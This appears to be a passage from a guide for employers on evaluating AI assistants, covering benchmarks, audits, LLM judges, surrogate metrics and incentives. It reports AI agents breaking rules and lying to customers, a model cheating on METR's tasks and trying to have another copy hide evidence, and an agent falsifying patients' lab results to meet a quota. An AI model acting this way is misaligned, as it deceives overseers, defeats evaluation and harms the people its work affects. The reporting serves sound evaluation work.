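Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes involved a violation. On the shop tasks, the stricter count also reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral, so a company choosing between them by task success would have picked the one that broke the rules more often.

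These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. Among GPT-5's airline violations, about 35% were actions that broke the rules and 30% were false statements about them. Kimi's were mostly false statements. Telling a customer the wrong refund policy is a different problem from issuing a forbidden refund. GPT-5 also judged the models' work, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, but this check could not find violations that GPT-5 had missed.

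The share is far lower on some other tests. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that in a newer version of the airline test, 1 of 152 successful runs broke a rule in one setting and 10 of 189 in another. A forbidden change to the database usually left it in the wrong state, so the agent failed the task. A different model on the same kind of task broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful runs, and the figure was 71 of 570 on a test that included banking. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which simulates business software, agents passed every check for forbidden actions in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at tasks that had such checks. Most of their failures came from leaving out something the task required.

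This does not give a general rate at which success counts miss rule violations, and an employer should not expect one. The rate depends on whether breaking the rule changes what the count checks. For example, if an agent refunds the correct amount without the required approval, the final record looks perfect.

Success counts also discourage agents from stopping to ask. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. If the agent guesses and has a 60% chance of being right (an invented figure), its expected score is 0.6. If it asks and the test counts the task as unfinished, it scores zero. Some tests of web agents have given zero both to agents that stop and to agents that leak a credit card number. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a control that makes agents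 pause when they lack information or permission. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions in 144 scenarios, but its usability score on authorised tasks was only 75% to 92%. A company that added such a control would probably see its completion rate fall, and would need to know how many of the lost completions should have been blocked.

### Three scores for the same runs at METR

Even testers who look for rule-breaking have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR usually reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

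METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
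|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

An ordinary success rate would have moved much less. If an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes. A time horizon is more sensitive because METR has to estimate the task length at which success drops to half. If the model appears to succeed at most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond anything in the test. The 270-hour estimate is many times the length of a day-long task. Discarding the cheating runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

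METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. An employer has it easier because it rarely needs a single number. It can separately report the share of tasks an agent completed within the rules and the share it completed by breaking them. Both shares still depend on detecting cheating, and any cheating METR missed counted as success in all three figures.

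METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would catch worse things too. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared give that worry some basis, because they included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. Still, METR's argument makes it hard to treat any incident count as good news without independent evidence that detection still works. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

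### Whether newer models break fewer rules

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent ones broke markedly fewer rules in simulated customer service, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Consistency improved much less, and agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite what seems to be an earlier version of this study, with 14 models, as evidence that violations persist while accuracy improves. The current version supports the weaker claim that violations persist but have become less common, and that severe ones are rare.

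Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with severity set at 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. Even this can hide a good deal. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does an agent that commits a serious one in 2.5% of tasks. Most employers would much prefer the first agent.

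AI agents behave worse when a task comes with a performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work scenarios where the honest result fell short of a goal. One agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial and found only 30. It rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients on file and called this a data correction. A dashboard would have shown 55 invitations, enough to meet the quota.

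Rates of intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40% to 62.8%, and GPT's rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5.

The researchers built loopholes into these scenarios, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents falsify records in ordinary work. Language models did all the scoring, and no human checked it. The comparison between versions is more useful to an employer because it gives a reason to retest an agent after every update, even one that makes it better at its tasks.

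### Misuse by staff and use of unapproved tools

None of these studies shows how often employees deliberately misuse an assistant. Sharma and colleagues were studying harm to the user, so they filtered out conversations in which the user had malicious intent. Nobody in the Business and Trade interviews mentioned breaking policy, but that is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

Staff can also take their requests to a chatbot the company has not approved, which leaves no record in the company's logs. In the invented company, this is a third possible explanation for a drop from 20 reports to 15.

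| Situation | Total misuse | Misuse in the company's logs | Detection rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Misuse falls | 30 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Misuse rises, detection falls | 60 | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| Ten cases move to unapproved tools | 40 | 30 | 50% | 15 |

A stricter guardrail could easily cause the last of these. When it blocks harmless requests, employees can take those elsewhere too, and they may include confidential documents.

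Surveys are a poor way to measure how much of this goes on. They ask people to admit to breaking a rule, and some come from companies that sell software to block unapproved tools. Some employees can't answer accurately even if they want to, like the civil servants who mixed up the licensed Copilot and Copilot Chat.

Network records are better, since they show how many work devices connect to other AI services and roughly how much data they send. They don't cover personal phones or show whether someone uploaded a contract or asked for a recipe. An employer could compare the records from before and after it changes a guardrail. If refusals and incident reports fall while traffic to outside chatbots rises, part of the drop is probably due to employees moving the same use to those chatbots.

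### How much a clean audit proves

An employer can avoid relying on reports by having someone read a random sample of conversations, but finding no harm in that sample is weaker evidence than most people expect.

If a proportion *p* of conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

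(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An auditor who finds no harmful use in 300 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful use is below about 3/300, or 1%. The table shows how many harmful conversations a company with 100,000 conversations a month could still have after such a result.

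| Conversations read, none harmful | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful conversations still possible in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |

If 60 of the 100,000 conversations were harmful, an audit of 300 would miss all of them about 84% of the time. Reading 5,000 instead, at two minutes each, would take 167 hours, about a month of one person's work. If the audit of 300 did find one harmful conversation, that would suggest a rate of 0.33%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%.

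The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. An employer can have an LLM judge read far more conversations than people could, but then has to correct the result for the judge's errors.

The simple rule also assumes that the sampled conversations are independent. Claude Opus 4.7 had a clean record across 80 runs in the test by Li and colleagues, but these were two versions of each of 40 scenarios, so the researchers calculated the upper limit from 40 and got 8.81%. The simple rule gives 7.5% because it puts the full 5% chance of error on one side, while the researchers used a two-sided interval with 2.5% on each side. Similarly, a company learns much less about its whole staff from 300 conversations with a dozen employees than from 300 with different people.

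For an agent, the auditor should sample whole sessions. OpenAI's incidents would have been hard to recognise from single actions picked at random.

### Reading more where harm is likely

Auditors can find more harm in the same time by oversampling, which means reading a larger share of the conversations in risky categories. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 100,000 conversations concern salaries, exports of customer data or security settings, and 50 of the 60 harmful conversations are among them. A random sample of 1,000 would include 0.6 harmful conversations on average. If the auditors instead read 800 from the risky group and 200 from the rest, they would expect to find about 20.

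They can't report this as a rate of 20 in 1,000, or 2%, because they deliberately looked where harm was common. They have to weight each group by its share of all conversations:

overall rate = 0.02 × (20/800) + 0.98 × (0/200) = 0.05%.

This gives an estimate of 50 harmful conversations a month, close to the true 60. But the auditors have learned very little about the other 98,000, because 200 clean samples only put the upper limit for harmful conversations in that group at 1.5%, or 1,470. Oversampling helps auditors find harmful cases and learn from them, but it is a poor way to show that the rest are safe. The auditors therefore still need to read some conversations from outside the risky group, partly because their idea of what is risky may be wrong. Before its model published those benchmark results, OpenAI might not have put a public coding contest in the risky group.

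### What audits cost staff

Staff tell an assistant things they would not tell their manager. They ask how to word a complaint about a colleague, what a diagnosis means for their sick leave, or whether a contract lets them work for a competitor. Some civil servants in the Business and Trade trial relied on Copilot because of a disability. Reviewing these conversations intrudes on staff privacy. Oversampling risky conversations makes the intrusion worse, because sensitive topics such as pay and grievances are likely to count as risky, so reviewers read the conversations of people who raise them more often.

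Auditing also has a practical drawback, because employees who learn that someone reads their conversations may move the private ones to their phones. The audit then finds less harm, partly because some of it has moved to those phones.

Sharma and colleagues reduced the intrusion by having language models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. The researchers did not look at any user's data without permission. The automation loses some accuracy. The first automatic screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the main classifier came within one point of the human rating on a four-point scale more than 95% of the time. These results are accurate enough to estimate how common a problem is, but not to support an accusation against anyone.

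An employer also has to deal with individual cases, which summaries can't settle. A model could screen everything, with people reading only what it flags and a small random sample to catch what it misses. A reviewer outside the employee's chain of command, who sees no names unless a case is serious, intrudes much less than a manager with access to the logs. Staff will also accept the audit more readily if the employer tells them about it in advance and keeps the results out of performance reviews.

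## Testing whether a metric tracks the outcome

Audits show an employer what its assistant did, but most decisions about the tool still rest on proxies. Before relying on a proxy, the employer should write down the outcome it wants and the decision the number will inform. It should then list the steps that are supposed to connect the two and test each one.

Suppose an IT department has to decide whether to replace its help-desk assistant with a new version. It wants employees to get their computer problems fixed quickly, and its dashboard shows thumbs-up ratings. A higher rating is a good reason to switch only if every link in this chain holds:

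| Link | How it can break | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The new version gives more correct answers | It only sounds more confident | IT staff grade answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Correct answers solve problems | Employees lack the permissions to apply the fix | Check who contacts the help desk about the same problem within a week |
| People with solved problems give a thumbs up | They close the window and go back to work | Compare ratings with those repeat contacts |
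| The ratings represent all users | A few people give most of them | Count the raters and question a random sample of everyone else |

How much testing is worthwhile depends on the decision. Ratings from a handful of users can help engineers find broken answers, because a false lead wastes only a few minutes, but they are too little evidence to justify a large licence contract.

### Ratings from a few users

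*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes the early days of an assistant that Adobe built into a data platform for its business customers. Users left no rating on 76% of interactions. Two of the ten customer organisations gave no ratings at all, and about 30% of the feedback came from one person.

Of the rated interactions, 45% got a positive rating. Without the one very active rater, the figure could be anywhere from 21%, if that person gave only positive ratings, to 64%, if they gave only negative ones. Collecting more ratings from the same few people wouldn't help.

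The users also seemed unaware of many errors. An early version had an error rate above 50%, but customers did not report anything like that in surveys. Maharaj and colleagues concluded that people mind some errors less than others, and sorted them by severity:

- Severity 0: the answer looks right but is wrong.
- Severity 1: the answer looks wrong, and the user can't get a better one.
- Severity 2: the answer looks wrong, but the user can recover, for example by rephrasing the question.

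Another explanation is that users did not notice the severity 0 errors. Both may be true, but this one is much less reassuring.

Adobe used these labels instead of ratings to decide what to fix. Non-specialists labelled large numbers of interactions in which customer data was masked, and engineers studied a sample of the errors to find their causes. Adobe also added a filter for questions outside the assistant's subject. The filter removed many convincing wrong answers but also rejected some valid questions, so Adobe let users override it. The mistaken rejections continued, but they moved from severity 1 to the less serious severity 2, an improvement that a plain error count would not have shown.

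Human labelling dealt with the unrepresentative ratings, but Adobe still assumed that a more correct assistant would make its customers more productive. In 2024 it was only planning the experiments that could test this assumption.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

People can label only a small part of an assistant's traffic, so an employer may have an LLM judge label the rest. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is

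observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of 100,000 conversations. The true rate is then

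(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6%.

About 2,600 conversations were harmful, and the judge caught about 2,080 of them. It also flagged about 2,920 harmless ones, so its raw count of 5,000 is nearly twice the true number, and most of the flags are false alarms. A single agreement score, such as the kappa for the judge in the MedTech study, is not enough to correct the raw count because it doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms.

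Sensitivity and specificity have to come from a calibration set, which is a set of conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed rate in *n* conversations and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ comes from *m*₀ harmless conversations and the sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ harmful ones. With 200 harmless and 100 harmful conversations in the calibration set, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from zero to more than 5%. With 2,000 harmless ones, it narrows to 1.6% to 3.6%. When harm is rare, the harmless conversations matter most, because a small error in the specificity affects nearly all the traffic.

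The employer might do better without the judge here. If people spent the same effort reading 2,100 random conversations, the interval would be about 1.9% to 3.3%. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labelling alone only if the judge is accurate and the true rate isn't too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though one did on an easier benchmark. Even a judge that estimates rates poorly can help auditors find harmful conversations to read.

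The correction breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless conversations at almost the same rate. If the sum is 1.1, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

Very rare harm is hard to measure even with a good judge. A judge with 97% specificity flags 3% of conversations when none of them is harmful. A true harm rate of 0.06%, as in the earlier audit example, would raise that only to about 3.05%. If the judge flags 2% one month, the formula gives a harm rate of −1.3%, and the employer can conclude only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure.

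Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on another assistant can be worse than not correcting them at all. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well away from zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 for Qwen's.

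On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates for them did not differ clearly. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. An employer comparing two versions of an assistant therefore needs labelled conversations from each.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the human labels:

true rate ≈ human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

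The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is, and falls to zero for a useless judge, leaving only the human result. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues point out that such methods become biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of conversations from the traffic. An employer that has oversampled risky conversations would need to reweight them first.

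### PARADISE and the choice of outcome

An accurate score can still measure something that doesn't matter. *Criterion validity* is how closely a measure is associated with the external outcome it is meant to serve. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed an early way to test this for spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone timetable services.

In the PARADISE method, people carry out set tasks with a system and rate their satisfaction. Researchers measure task success by whether the person and the system exchanged the right information, using kappa to allow for chance. They also count costs, such as the number of utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings. Regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction:

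performance = α × *N*(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × *N*(*c*ᵢ).

κ is task success, each *c* is a cost, and α and *w* are the weights. *N* converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that the weights are comparable.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable systems. Only task success and the number of corrections predict satisfaction independently, with weights of 0.40 and 0.78. The total number of utterances doesn't, because it rises and falls with the number of corrections. System A has the higher average task success, 0.83 against 0.66, but its users need 27 utterances for corrections, compared with 10 for system B. A formula using these weights gives B the higher score, although the difference isn't statistically significant.

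PARADISE treats user satisfaction as the outcome, so a system that is less tiresome to use can score higher even if it makes more mistakes and some travellers end up on the wrong train. An employer can keep PARADISE's regression but replace satisfaction with an outcome closer to what it wants, such as whether the employee had to contact the help desk again.

Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without collecting more ratings. Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that the weights hold for other systems or tasks, and later tests support the warning. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), predictions carried over to one new system much better than to another, and the method couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

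### Do scores for sales conversations predict purchases?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used purchases as the outcome in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where consultants sell subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. An LLM judge scored 60 conversations between human consultants and parents on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5. Payment records confirmed that 25 had led to a purchase and 35 had not.

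| Quality | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing, or judging when to press on and when to pause | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two correlations remained significant after a correction for testing seven qualities. The total correlated less strongly with sales than either of those two qualities did, probably because it included qualities that had little to do with sales. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Raising the weight on pacing to 40% and dropping memory increased the total's correlation to 0.35, which is no better than pacing alone.

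In each of four rounds, they also fitted weights to three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The fitted weights beat equal weights in three rounds, but each test had only 15 conversations and the results varied widely.

Comparing the scores of conversations with and without a sale can easily mislead. In Chen and colleagues' pilot study of 14 conversations, those without a sale had the higher average score. But all three sales came from human consultants. The platform's AI agent scored well on memory but made no sales in its ten conversations. When Chen and colleagues looked only at human consultants, higher scores went with more sales. The main results therefore don't show which qualities predict sales by an AI agent.

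Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ones. Chen and colleagues argue that memory is irrelevant to these sales and that the judge did not mismeasure it, but they can't rule out mismeasurement without such a check. The scores and purchases also came from the same conversations, so the study doesn't show that a score could predict a later sale.

The sample makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Conversations that ended in a purchase made up 42% of the sample, but only about 0.5% of all conversations on the platform. If the gap in pacing scores between buyers and others were the same in ordinary traffic, the correlation between pacing scores and purchases would be only about 0.06. The platform could still use the scores to compare large groups of conversations, but could hardly use them to predict whether a particular conversation would end in a sale.

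What happens after a purchase also matters. Half of the successful conversations Chen and colleagues examined showed a loss of trust after the sale, and 43% mentioned a refund.

A consultant may also seem good at pacing because a willing buyer gives them no resistance to push against. In that case, training consultants to score higher would not bring in more buyers. After the platform changed its AI agent's instructions, the agent's pacing score rose from 1.6 to 2.7. Chen and colleagues say only a randomised test with purchases as the outcome could show whether the change helped sales.

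### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement they use in place of an outcome, such as survival, that takes longer to observe. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack looked like a promising surrogate. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial explains that people who had them were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs could suppress the extra beats.

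The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* describes how the trial randomly assigned a drug or a placebo to patients whose arrhythmias the drugs had suppressed. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Those two drugs improved the proxy, arrhythmia suppression, but more than doubled the death rate.

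Researchers therefore ask for more than a correlation between patients. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two questions:

- **Individual level:** do patients with a better surrogate result have a better outcome?
- **Trial level:** do treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more?

In breast cancer, a surrogate can predict how individual patients fare but say little about how much a treatment helps. Patients with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment had less than half the risk of a relapse or other serious event. But across 12 trials with almost 12,000 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no detectable tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. Disease-free survival worked well as a surrogate in trials of a different kind of breast cancer treatment, where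 the effect on it explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a correlated surrogate can fail, all of which could apply to an assistant. One is that a treatment can affect the outcome by a route other than the surrogate. For example, an update might make answers faster, which users like, but also less accurate. Another is that the surrogate and the outcome can share a cause, such as the employees' skill.

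People may also act on the surrogate. Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumour remains, which helps those patients catch up with the others. Similarly, if the help desk phones everyone who gives a thumbs down and fixes their problem, a version of the assistant with worse ratings could end up with just as many solved problems as one with better ratings.

To test an assistant's metric at the trial level, an employer needs several experiments that measured both the metric and the outcome. These invented results come from four changes to a help-desk assistant, in percentage points:

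| Change | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | +6 | 0 |
| Faster model | +4 | −2 |
| Updated company documents | +2 | +5 |
| Links to sources | +1 | +4 |

Satisfied users might well have had more of their problems solved than dissatisfied users under every version, but a team that kept the two changes with the biggest gains in satisfaction would still pick the wrong two. Four experiments are too few for a reliable estimate, and the uncertainty was large even in some of the cancer research.

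A surrogate that passes the test can also become less reliable later. Across ten early trials in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. Across 22 later trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest this was because patients in the later trials had more treatments available once their disease had progressed. An employer should repeat its check of the metric after a major change to the assistant or to the work.

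### Measuring the outcome directly

Few employers will have enough past experiments to validate a metric this way, so for an expensive decision they should measure the outcome itself. They can do this through *randomised access*, assigning licences by lottery and comparing staff who got one with staff who did not. The comparison has to include licence holders who never open the tool, because comparing only users would again over-represent the keenest staff.

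The main practical difficulty is size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

16 × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the effect. Suppose support staff close 20 cases a week on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Detecting a gain of one case takes about 1,000 people in each group. If only 60% of licence holders use the tool, the average gain shrinks to 0.6 cases and each group needs about 2,800. Averaging each person's results over several weeks, or comparing them with earlier ones, can reduce these numbers.

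Randomised access also makes some people wait for a tool that might help them, and stops managers from giving licences to the staff they think need them most. Licence holders may do tasks for colleagues who don't have licences, which hides part of the effect. Randomising whole teams reduces this problem but requires more people, because teammates tend to resemble each other. It is best to run the experiment early, before staff become as unwilling to work without AI as METR's developers were.

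In a *staggered rollout*, every team eventually gets the tool, but the employer draws lots to decide which teams start in January, March or May. Teams that are still waiting serve as the comparison group. MedTech's branches did something similar by accident, though without drawing lots, when they cut the query quota. This method often takes little extra effort because large organisations introduce software in stages anyway. However, the last teams wait a few months longer for the tool, and support staff have to run two sets of procedures during the rollout. The comparison ends when the last team starts, so the employer learns little about effects that take a year to appear.

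The employer can measure slow effects with a *long-run holdout*, a small random group that stays without the tool, or on an older version, for a year or more. The comparison could reveal that early enthusiasm has worn off, that AI-written code has become hard to maintain, or that staff have lost skills. If 250 of 5,000 support staff are in the holdout, the confidence interval for the difference in weekly cases is about one case either way, so the employer would probably detect a gain of 10% but not one of 2%.

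A holdout mainly burdens the people in it, who go without any benefit for the whole period. Some will change jobs or turn to an unapproved chatbot, which weakens the comparison. The employer may also have to pay to maintain the old version. It should give everyone security fixes and exempt from the holdout staff who rely on the assistant because of a disability.

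## Setting targets, limits and vetoes

A metric that has reliably tracked the outcome for years can stop doing so once people's pay depends on it. After testing a metric, an employer therefore has to decide how strongly to reward people for improving it, and which results should stop a launch even if the others are good.

### When a weaker reward works better

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic economic model of this problem. It starts from a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because a reward changes how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

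A product team might divide its time between raising the satisfaction score, which is easy to measure, and looking for harmful answers, which is hard to measure. Team members on a fixed salary have little reason to object to the split their manager asks for. But if they earn a bonus for each extra point of satisfaction, they give up bonus money for every hour they spend looking for harm.

When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

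α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much doing one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as people do more of it. The best reward is smaller when the worker's dislike of risk, *r*, or the measurement error, σ², is larger.

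Suppose the satisfaction score has no measurement error, *B*₁ is 10 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5. If looking for harmful answers were worthless (*B*₂ = 0), the best reward for satisfaction would be 10. If *B*₂ is 8, the best reward falls to 6. If *B*₂ is 20, it falls to zero, so the employer should pay no bonus for satisfaction, even though satisfaction is valuable and the employer can measure it perfectly.

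The result depends on how the tasks interact. If work on one task makes the other easier, as when a better log search tool helps with both, *C*₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so a team that would neglect both tasks on a fixed salary may need a bonus.

Most of the support for the model is theoretical, and some is observational. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay. This suggests that companies behave roughly as the model predicts, but not that weaker rewards improve their results. Halving the query quota at MedTech is closer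 to a direct test, since the queries that disappeared were mostly padding, though a quota with a fine differs from a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an employer cannot measure and reward what it wants, it can also restrict what people do, for example by limiting private business during working hours. The equivalent for an assistant would be a limit on harmful answers.

### A weighted score or a hard limit

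Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of its assistant. It could score each version by taking its satisfaction score and subtracting half a point for each harmful answer per 10,000, or it could reject any version that gives more than six harmful answers per 10,000.

| | Satisfaction | Harmful answers per 10,000 | Weighted score | Within the limit of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80 | 5 | 77.5 | Yes |
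| Version B | 84 | 12 | 78 | No |

B wins on the weighted score, but the limit rules it out. If the company subtracted 0.6 points per harmful answer instead of 0.5, A would win by 77 to 76.8, so the weighted result depends on a weight that somebody may have picked because it was a round number.

A weighted score also lets high user satisfaction make up for harm. A version with a satisfaction score of 95 and 30 harmful answers per 10,000 would score 80 and beat both A and B. Trading one measure against another is reasonable for, say, speed and length of answers, because the same users gain and lose. It is harder to defend when one employee gets a more helpful assistant and another has their medical records exposed.

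A hard limit of six harmful answers would reject a version with seven and a satisfaction score of 95, but accept one with six and a score of 60. It also gives the team no reason to reduce harmful answers from six to two. The company can avoid some of these problems by rejecting every version over the limit and ranking the rest by weighted score.

Chance also affects which versions pass. If the company tests each version on 10,000 answers, a version with a true rate of five harmful answers per 10,000 will fail about 24% of the time by producing seven or more. A version with a true rate of twelve will pass about 5% of the time. With 40,000 answers and a limit of 24, the worse version would almost never pass, but the better one would still fail about 16% of the time because its true rate is so close to the limit. If the company instead demands 95% confidence that the true rate is below six,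 the better version would need a test of about 150,000 answers to have a 50% chance of passing. Whoever sets a limit has to say which of these rules applies.

A manager who answers for both incidents and refusals should set the limit, after consulting the people whom the harm would affect. The product team should not set it alone, because its launch depends on meeting the limit. Security staff may choose a limit that almost nothing can meet if management blames them for incidents but never for refusals. Different harms also need different limits, since a leaked salary is worse than a rude reply.

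An overly strict limit can block many harmless requests. Suppose a tighter filter reduces version A's harmful answers from five to two per 10,000 but makes it refuse another 3% of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Staff then face about 100 more refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That may be acceptable if the prevented answers would have exposed medical records, but not if they would only have been rude.

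A strict limit can increase harm by keeping an older version in use. If the current assistant gives nine harmful answers per 10,000, rejecting a replacement that gives seven because it exceeds the limit leaves staff with the worse one. The company needs a rule for this case, such as allowing the replacement for three months while the team works to improve it, or switching off the feature that causes most of the harm.

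Arithmetic can show what each rule would do, but whether to set hard limits depends on which trade-offs a company should refuse to make.

### Counter-metrics in online experiments

Companies that run websites have much more experience with such decisions, because they test thousands of changes a year on randomly chosen users. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) recommends that an organisation agree on an *overall evaluation criterion*, a measure of what its experiments are supposed to achieve. Ideally this is a single number, which may be a weighted combination of several metrics. It has to respond to a change within a week or two, and there should be good reason to believe that improving it causes long-term success. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) explains that changes often improve one metric and worsen another, so the organisation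 needs an agreed way to settle the trade-off.

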